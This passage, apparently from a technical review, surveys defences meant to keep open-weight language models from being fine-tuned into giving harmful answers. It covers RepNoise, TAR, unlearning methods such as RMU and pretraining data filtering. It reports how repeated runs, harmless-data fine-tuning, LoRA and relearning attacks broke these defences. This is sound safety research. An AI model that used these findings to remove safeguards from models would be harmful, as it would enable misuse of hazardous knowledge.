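The term $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the model's error on harmless text, which should stay low. The term $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is its error on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training increase this error. The term $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. Without it, the model became worse at writing harmful answers but kept the underlying representations, and stronger attacks brought the answers back.

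The team attacked versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat in six ways that varied in strength. An automated classifier scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1.

| Version | Harmfulness before | Range after six attacks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 | 0.46 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.74–0.76 | not reported |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.45 |

All three versions had the same score before tampering, but afterwards their scores differed by up to a factor of nine. Rosati and colleagues also ran other tests before tampering and found that RepNoise made the models neither safer nor less safe in use. Training on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions (the middle row) gave no protection, and under the mildest attack that version did much worse than the undefended model (0.75 against 0.47). Guo and colleagues later found a similar reversal when they added 256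 safety examples to released models.

RepNoise depended on changes to the network's early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze roughly the first ten layers during defence training, the protection vanished, with scores of 0.72 to 0.73 after attack. Freezing the layers from the 20th on made almost no difference. The researchers take this as evidence that RepNoise removes harmful information throughout the model, while other methods only suppress it near the output.

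One of their own controls casts doubt on that explanation. They also fine-tuned a model with random weights, which had no knowledge, and with the larger attack dataset its harmfulness rose to between 0.82 and 0.86. If RepNoise had merely removed information, the defended model should have learned from the same data at least as readily, but its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.13. Something in the defended model's weights seems to have obstructed this particular kind of training, and such an obstruction might be easier to get around than missing knowledge. The control also exposes a weakness of the classifier, because a model with no knowledge can score high by learning to imitate the style of harmful answers, even though it can hardly offer much real help.

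Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks could defeat RepNoise, and that it failed when the attacker's questions came from a different collection than the developer's. A developer is unlikely to guess which collection an attacker will use.

### Models that break when someone misuses them

Another approach is to try to make the model useless once an attacker has changed its weights. Henderson and colleagues proposed this in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), using a small language model that classifies text. They simulated an attacker's training, as TAR later did, and adjusted the starting weights so that the model would learn the unwanted task badly. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated it with their WMDP tests.

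| Subject | Version | Hazardous knowledge before | After | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Biosecurity | Self-destructing | 31.2% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 47.8% | 47.8% | 68.2% |
| Chemical security | Self-destructing | 29.9% | 33.6% | 47.8% |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 46.4% | 46.4% | 68.2% |
| Cybersecurity | Self-destructing | 26.6% | 35.1% | 36.0% |

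The adapted version of the Henderson group's method gave real resistance to tampering in chemical security, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 18 to 32 points. TAR lowered them by 8 to 13 points and left models with less knowledge of hazardous material after attack in all three subjects. A rival team made the adaptation, so Henderson's group might have achieved better results with the method.

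SEAM, a self-destructing method from 2025, ties harmful and harmless learning together more explicitly. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of its error on harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the harmful error changes the harmless error by about

$$-\eta\; g_h \cdot g_b.$$

SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions. The product $g_h \cdot g_b$ is then negative, so the change is positive, and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at other tasks. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, SEAM also strengthened baseline refusal, cutting harmful answers on three benchmarks from 5–13% to 0–2%. But they found that defended models with baselines this low could still become largely compliant through changes that require few resources and no fine-tuning.

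### Repeating the published tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-tested the released RepNoise model and the biosecurity versions of TAR. It mostly used the kinds of attack that each method was claimed to withstand and varied small details of the test.

Repeating the same attack was enough to break both defences. The original RepNoise code always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of three attack strengths, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR. The original TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and the third restored the biosecurity score to about 45%. When repeated, each attack raised the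 score above 60% at least once. The published figures for both defences fell within the range of the repeats, but an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result.

Replacing the original training code with a widely used library made the attacks on both models more reliable. The first release of TAR failed even before any tampering, and its low baseline score on biosecurity came partly from the form of the question. It scored about 25% in the standard test, but more than 45% when the team put the same questions in Llama's chat format and graded the full written answers.

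Harmless data could also undo both defences. Fine-tuning on 100 examples with no harmful content largely restored harmful answers in the model trained with RepNoise. For TAR, the harmless data that its developers had chosen to preserve ordinary ability was enough. Harmless data can't teach a model dangerous facts that it lacks, so the information must have survived the defence training. Results from the randomly initialised model also suggested this about RepNoise.

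In the runs where TAR resisted fine-tuning, the first few steps produced enormous updates that seem to have broken the model. Qi and colleagues suspect that much of TAR's resistance comes from this instability. A more stable version of the attack recovered most of the biosecurity score every time.

Tamirisa's team revised their paper in response. They traced the chat-format problem to biosecurity material accidentally included in the supposedly harmless data, and fixed it by cleaning the data and retraining. Qi and colleagues confirmed the fix, but found the new version oversensitive to ordinary biology questions. Tamirisa's team also discovered that their software had been overriding the random seeds, so the test attacks had presented examples in orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected this, resistance was consistent for about 500 steps but varied widely by 1,000, the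 length of Qi's tests.

The two teams' results are therefore more consistent than they look. Under many full fine-tuning attacks, TAR seems to hold for several hundred steps, while an older method for removing knowledge failed in under 20. A test that follows the whole run, like *TamperTest*, would detect this difference. The added resistance is still a small obstacle because fine-tuning steps take little compute, and it doesn't extend to every fine-tuning method. Tamirisa's team had already found that LoRA largely broke the safeguard.

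Qi and colleagues still see some value in such defences, which they compare to a safe rated to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and they want developers to limit claims about tamper resistance in the same way.

### Defended models in TamperBench

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran the same searches for damaging attacks on five defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct models as on the undefended releases. TAR did best, with a worst-case StrongREJECT score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. With a grader that accepted answers in words, TAR's score rose to 0.24, still far below the 0.40 or more that every other defended model scored.

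This loss makes the gain in resistance hard to interpret, for the same reasons as with TamperBench's smallest models. Weaker answers lower the harmfulness score by themselves, and the limit on lost ability for TAR is only about 1.8 percentage points, roughly one standard error.

CRL, a defence that separates a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless text, helped only against accidental tampering. It lowered average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks stayed at 0.85.

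Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Four of the seven (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama model's MMLU-Pro score to between 0.07 and 0.09, and average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70. The settings may partly explain these results. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's mix of data did similar damage, so the defence algorithm itself doesn't seem to cause the loss of ability.

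The team searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR, since a defence might fail only because its settings were badly chosen. They tuned each against a much weaker attack, with few training steps and little harmful data. Booster then cut harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 base model. Under the full-strength attack, every tuned model still scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness. Tuning could therefore help a company whose customers fine-tune models on data containing a little harmful material, but it did not stop an attacker trying to remove the safeguards.

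### Rehearsing longer attacks

Defenders can reply that these methods failed because they trained models against weak attacks. TAR's own results offer some support for this. Resistance lasted longer as Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64. An early version of TAR was vulnerable to one kind of attack, which raised the biosecurity score to 58.7%. After the team added a short form of that attack to the training, the attack raised the score to only 29.7%, and the average score across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

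Long rehearsals are expensive because TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers a cheaper way in a method called PATCHER. It runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights, $\delta$, and reuses that change for many updates. The defender minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

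where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the model's error on examples of safe answers. The first term trains the model to answer safely after the attack, and the second to do so before it. The number $\alpha$ sets how much effort goes into each, so the two properties appear as separate terms in one formula.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for long rehearsals. If the simulated attack has $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the real one has $T_{\text{test}}$, the relative error $\sigma$ in the defender's estimate of the best update satisfies, for small learning rates $\eta$,

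$$\sigma \;\le\; \eta\,\big(M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2),$$

where $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ are constants that depend on the model and data. Rehearsing an attack as long as the real one removes the second term. The first remains, and it grows with the length of the real attack. The argument also assumes that the developer rehearses with the attacker's own data.

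The main experiments used full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on three sets of harmful data. The table gives the attack success rates afterwards on AdvBench, one of three benchmarks of harmful requests.

| Defence | Harmful data A | Harmful data B | Harmful data C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
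| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER had the lowest rate in all nine combinations of data and benchmark, and the paper reports that it preserved the model's usefulness. The benefit varied greatly, however. The reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% in the abstract all come from set A, where PATCHER did best. On AdvBench with set C, PATCHER's rate was less than 5 points below that of ordinary safety training, which is within the variation between runs.

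TAR, a method designed to make models resist fine-tuning, did worse than ordinary safety training in every combination. However, a competing team tested it on a much smaller model than its developers had used.

PATCHER is the strongest evidence so far that longer rehearsals improve resistance to full fine-tuning, but it has not yet been independently re-tested as RepNoise and TAR were. The developer also has to choose the rehearsal's length and data before release, and an attacker can then choose a longer attack or different data.

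## Unlearned knowledge and how quickly fine-tuning restores it

Unlearning is appealing because an attacker can't recover dangerous knowledge from a model that has none, however long the attack. The baseline for an unlearned model is a low score on a test of the removed subject, rather than a high refusal rate. The question is then whether a lower score predicts that the model will need more fine-tuning to regain the knowledge.

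### The WMDP test and the RMU method

Most studies of dangerous knowledge use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the multiple-choice benchmark Tamirisa and colleagues used to test TAR. Researchers consider unlearning successful when a model's WMDP score falls close to the 25% expected from guessing but its scores on general tests such as MMLU stay high.

A low score on held-out questions cannot show whether a model's knowledge is gone or only hidden. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out that researchers treat the model's answers to such questions as enough to show what knowledge remains, even when the unlearning method changes the model's weights.

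The researchers who built WMDP also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which most later studies use as a reference. RMU needs a "forget set" of texts about the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary texts. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2,$$

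where $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations at one chosen layer, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far to push along it. The first term drives the activations for dangerous texts towards a meaningless point, which leaves later layers with little to work from. The second keeps the activations for ordinary texts where they were.

When *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied RMU to the chat model Zephyr-7B, the WMDP score fell from 63.9% to 30.8% in biosecurity and from 42.7% to 27.2% in cybersecurity. The MMLU score fell from 58.8% to 53.9%. But RMU's formula rewards scrambled activations at one layer, and training can scramble them without removing the facts stored in the rest of the network's weights.

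### What relearning can establish

Relearning means fine-tuning an unlearned model to see how fast the removed knowledge returns. If the training data contains the test answers, a high score afterwards is little evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the model may have learned the answers again. Recovery is informative when the data does not contain the answers, as when fine-tuning on harmless data undid TAR.

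Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make this precise with the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact only if the mutual information between them is zero:

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

Someone who examined the unlearned weights could not tell which year was right, so no amount of training on unrelated facts could bring back the right year, except by luck.

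Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, showed early on that RMU fails this standard. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had apparently removed, as did removing certain directions from the model's activations. Jailbreaks that earlier work had reported as ineffective against unlearning also succeeded when the team applied them carefully. They question whether unlearning has any real advantage over ordinary safety training.

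Hu and colleagues studied the same weakness in 2024 under the name "benign relearning". *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) cites both teams for the finding that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning even when the data is scarce or shares little information with the removed material. Another version of the attack uses a small sample of the removed material itself. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this version to Hu's team as well. An attacker might well have such a sample, but the result is harder to interpret because the sample may contain or imply some of the tested facts.

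### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger dealt with this problem by choosing facts that do not help in guessing one another. They assembled questions about the years of twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP filtered to remove questions that relied on the same information. For each set, they trained Llama 3 8B to unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them (628 questions), and tested it on the remaining 157. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set.

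The measure of success for the attacker is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on them after the same retraining}}.$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Deeb and Roger conclude that the methods hid most of the information instead of removing it.

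The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions. A model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is already a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score, so the conclusion still holds.

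Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU unlearning on the set of historical dates until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, but retraining still restored high accuracy on the removed dates. After an extensive search for training settings, a model defended with RepNoise answered held-out questions about as well as the original model did after fine-tuning.

The results were different when the team fine-tuned the model on random, invented names and birth years and then tried to remove them. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the invented birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Tests that teach a model fictional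 facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

Failure to recover a fact is weaker evidence that it was removed than recovery is that it remained. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tried one hard case by training a model to conceal some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised accuracy on the concealed birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test still worked. The test can't be used for skills such as programming, though, because practising one part of a skill usually helps with the rest.

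### Eight unlearning methods under eleven attacks

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che and colleagues, compares test scores, resistance to prompts and resistance to tampering more broadly. The team used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added a public release of TAR, for a total of 65 models. They tried five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on each model.

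They rated the models before attack with an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (G_0 - G)}{W_0 - W_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Here $W$ is the WMDP biosecurity score, and $G$ measures general ability, half from conversation and half from two knowledge and reasoning tests. The subscript 0 marks the original model. A score of 1 means the model guesses at random on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability.

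The table shows the best version from each method. The two post-attack columns give the result of whichever attack worked best. ELM trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, and PB&J removes parts of the activations that matter for that subject. Latent adversarial training strengthens RMU by perturbing the model's activations during training.

| Method | WMDP before | After prompts | After tampering | Conversation (of 10) | Unlearning score |
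|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| RMU + latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
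| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.09 |

ELM had the lowest WMDP score before any attack and the highest after tampering, when it matched the original model. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between scores before attack and after tampering is about −0.59, so if anything, methods with lower starting scores recovered more. This correlation is not statistically significant, since with eight methods it would have to reach about 0.74 in magnitude, and the starting scores all lie within 8 points of one another. The results therefore don't show that better unlearning makes a model easier to tamper with, but they also don't support the idea that a low WMDP score predicts resistance.

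Resistance to prompt attacks was also a poor predictor of resistance to tampering. The best prompt attack raised the rerouted model's score by only 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. The rank correlation between scores after prompt attacks and scores after tampering was about −0.16, close to zero.

TAR was the only method that resisted tampering well. Just one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's score by more than 10 points. But the model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable.

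The team also calculated correlations between attacks across all 65 models, using the number of points that each attack added to the WMDP score. Different kinds of prompt attack tended to succeed on the same models, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Milder kinds of tampering, such as pruning weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, also tended to succeed on those models. Deliberate fine-tuning to recover biology knowledge was less closely correlated with the other attacks. A developer who tests only with prompts can therefore learn something about a model's resistance to other prompts and accidental damage, but much less about its resistance to deliberate fine-tuning.

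Deliberate fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of how much knowledge prompts could recover. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute in 60 models. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear because all 65 models came from applying only eight methods to one original model. Che and colleagues don't treat their p-values as formal tests because the models aren't independent.

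Recovery was also fast. A single training step on non-hazardous biology texts, which could hardly have taught the models the answers, raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The paper reports that all its fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but its list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step result.

### Models that behave alike and relearn at different speeds

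The methods in Che's comparison differ in many ways besides their test scores. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) removed most of these differences by training models to behave almost identically before comparing how fast they relearned.

Researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model with the same design on English alone. The English-only model served as an oracle, which shows how a model behaves if it has never seen the unwanted material. The researchers then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the divergence between the two models was close to zero. The bilingual model had then unlearned Korean perfectly, judging by its outputs.

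The team also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the oracle in the same way. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. The model that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the oracle. The pattern held at every learning rate they tried, and in a second experiment where the unwanted skill was multiplication and division and the wanted skill was addition and subtraction.

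In the notation used for refusals, the three models had nearly the same $H(M, a, 0)$ but different values of $H(M, a, c)$. No test of their outputs on this kind of text could have predicted the difference, because training had made those outputs match. The difference came from the history of their weights. The bilingual model still contained structure from its training on Korean, while the randomly initialized model had learned only from the oracle's outputs.

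The experiment is a limited guide to large models because the networks were tiny and the removed skills were broad and took up half the training data. Fine-tuning on Korean also teaches Korean, so regaining the language doesn't by itself show that any knowledge had survived. The evidence that some did is the difference in how quickly the bilingual model and the oracle learned Korean during fine-tuning.

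The result suggests that a developer can defend against relearning by applying an ordinary unlearning method and then training a fresh model to copy the unlearned one (distillation). The team tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. The copies relearned much more slowly than the models they copied, and in some cases they were nearly as slow as the oracle.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so the team also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights with random noise $N$ and then repairs the model by distillation:

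$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\beta N.$$

$\beta$ sets the noise strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger $\alpha$ slowed relearning, but the repair took more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as an oracle trained from scratch and used 60–80% as much computing power. It also required the developer to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted.

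The benefit was less clear on WMDP. Applying UNDO to Gemma-2-2B after unlearning with RMU or a similar method slowed relearning in both biosecurity and cybersecurity. But the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. A developer could distill on far more text, but nobody has yet shown that the full benefit carries over to a large model.

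### Equal forgetting, unequal recovery

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed unlearning methods published up to mid-2026 and found none that reliably produced a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. They also concluded that benchmarks such as WMDP measure changes in behaviour well but cannot prove that the knowledge is gone.

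Some newer methods do much better than RMU under the same relearning test. Xiao and colleagues compared a range of them on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's procedure, retraining on four fifths of the facts and testing on the rest. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions. The table lists the five methods that lowered that score to between 25% and 26.5%, and the peak score each reached during relearning.

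| Method | MMLU | Cybersecurity before | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 61.3% | 25.1% | 57.0% |
| MLP Breaking + SAM | 58.0% | 25.6% | 47.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% |

Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set. MLP Breaking pushes certain layers' outputs away from their original values. The other three add to a basic method: SAM looks for weights where small changes have little effect, CIR filters the training updates, and MCU is Xiao and colleagues' own proposal. The scores are within about 1 point of one another before relearning and up to 28.5 points apart afterwards. The two most durable versions also kept the most general ability, so their resistance didn't come from damage to the model.

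Xiao and colleagues explain the differences by looking at the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation across texts. Ordinary unlearning mostly shifts the activations along these, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of the shift. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, a simplified model of training predicts that after $T$ steps relearning will have reversed a share of about

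$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. Many texts share the dominant directions, which would explain why data without the removed facts can bring those facts back. MCU leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning objective, so that training has to change the minor ones. The prediction relies on a linear approximation of how networks learn, but the measured recovery was also greatest in the dominant directions for every method the team examined.

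A fair test of MCU has to account for differences in how much each model forgot. In the main cybersecurity results, the relearning attack raised the score for MLP Breaking with CIR from 20.2% to 37.2%, a gain of 17.0 points. Adding MCU cut the gain to 5.7 points, but half of that reduction came from starting at a higher score, 25.9%. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved each model after every pass through the data, ran the attack on every saved version and compared pairs that had forgotten the same amount.

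| Subject | Method | Before | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biosecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biosecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU's advantage shrank but did not disappear. This evidence is weak because the held-out fifths of the 203 cybersecurity and 144 biosecurity questions contain only about 41 and 29 questions. A 4-point difference in biosecurity equals little more than one question. The versions with MCU also had more unlearning steps (208 versus 96 in cybersecurity), which might have contributed to their durability.

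The effect of the same unlearning method can also last longer in one model than in another. After MLP Breaking with CIR, relearning raised the cybersecurity score by 13.7 points in Qwen3-8B and by 4.0 in Gemma 2 9B, though the two had started within 2 points of each other. Gemma 2 was also unusually hard to tamper with in two of the studies of refusal. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the models could have known different amounts about cybersecurity before unlearning.

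These comparisons reduce relearning to a single score, which doesn't show how quickly the knowledge returned. Choi and colleagues tracked recovery throughout fine-tuning and compared it with an oracle that had never seen the removed material. They used TOFU, a benchmark of fictional facts that researchers teach to a model and then try to remove. After unlearning a tenth of the facts, they retrained each model on a tenth of the removed material. During retraining, they measured how long a prefix of a removed answer each model needed to reproduce the rest.

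The oracle recovered little throughout relearning. Among the unlearned models, those treated with RMU rebounded sharply, while those treated with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to disfavour the removed answers, recovered least. NPO models stayed close to the oracle throughout when the update rule adjusted each weight matrix as a whole. RMU models relearned faster than NPO models, even though before relearning they had scored higher at both 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the paper's measure of how much memorised material was gone.

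NPO's durability may be partly due to the benchmark, TOFU, whose facts enter the model through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that two of their three methods removed such facts far more thoroughly than facts from pretraining. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on cybersecurity knowledge from pretraining, NPO lowered the score to 23.9%, but relearning raised it to 57.1%, almost exactly where it had started.

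## Filtering training data, and what could guarantee resistance

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents on the subject before pretraining. A model trained this way may be hard to make dangerous even if it refuses no requests.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on biology that stands in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total.

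The "strong" filter discarded every flagged document. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, but for the last 50 billion it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The keyword list was deliberately broad. It caught 98% of the relevant documents in two labelled test sets, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged in those sets were harmless. Filtering this way removes a good deal of ordinary science along with the dangerous material.

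The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The models had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens, so this comparison avoids most of the problems of comparing released models. The table gives their scores on MMLU and on the biosecurity part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | All biosecurity questions | Harder-to-guess questions | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
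|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The middle columns are there because WMDP is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, higher than either filtered model. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a further test, the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored close to chance.

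The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.6% on the harder-to-guess questions, so filtering would have to keep more knowledge out of a model that capable.

### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on papers about the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Those defences were representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, and a version of it strengthened with latent adversarial training. The team left out TAR because of the compute it requires and its side effects.

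Before tampering, rerouting did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the models rated each answer separately. Someone choosing a defence by the multiple-choice scores would have picked rerouting, which failed much sooner under tampering. Its effect also wore off quickly when the team fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

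The obstacle is still small in absolute terms. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but they don't know how much data an attack needs or how good it must be.

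*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Data was not an obstacle to reversing this, and fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more compute to recover, but a full attack run cost only about $50.

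Filtering can be combined with active suppression. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and, during pretraining, added steps that raised the model's error on such text. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The timing of suppression seems to matter, because raising the error after pretraining gives little protection, as the relearning results for gradient ascent showed. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn.

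### Refusal, and knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure refusal in their main models, which had no separate instruction tuning or refusal training and were tested only on choosing between answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can resist tampering without refusal training, but not whether a refusal score would have predicted that resistance.

A side experiment did score compliance with harmful requests, using two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another research group. That group had filtered toxic and harmful text out of one model's training data. Versions of the filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than versions of the unfiltered one, and they were considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance.

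O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not against a general willingness to comply, which requires no particular facts. The models in the side experiment were small, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, filtering cannot replace refusal training for tasks such as writing abuse, which almost any fluent model can already do.

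The team also measured how far a prompt can make up for the missing facts. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding rerouting made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. How much this matters depends on the task, because someone who already has the right paper can read it and gains from the model only if it can do something further with the contents.

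### Why missing information is not a guarantee

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati and colleagues, October 2026) argues that filtering does not prove tamper resistance, even if it leaves no information about the dangerous documents in the weights. The paper challenges the reasoning that an attacker would then have to start from nothing, which should take a long time.

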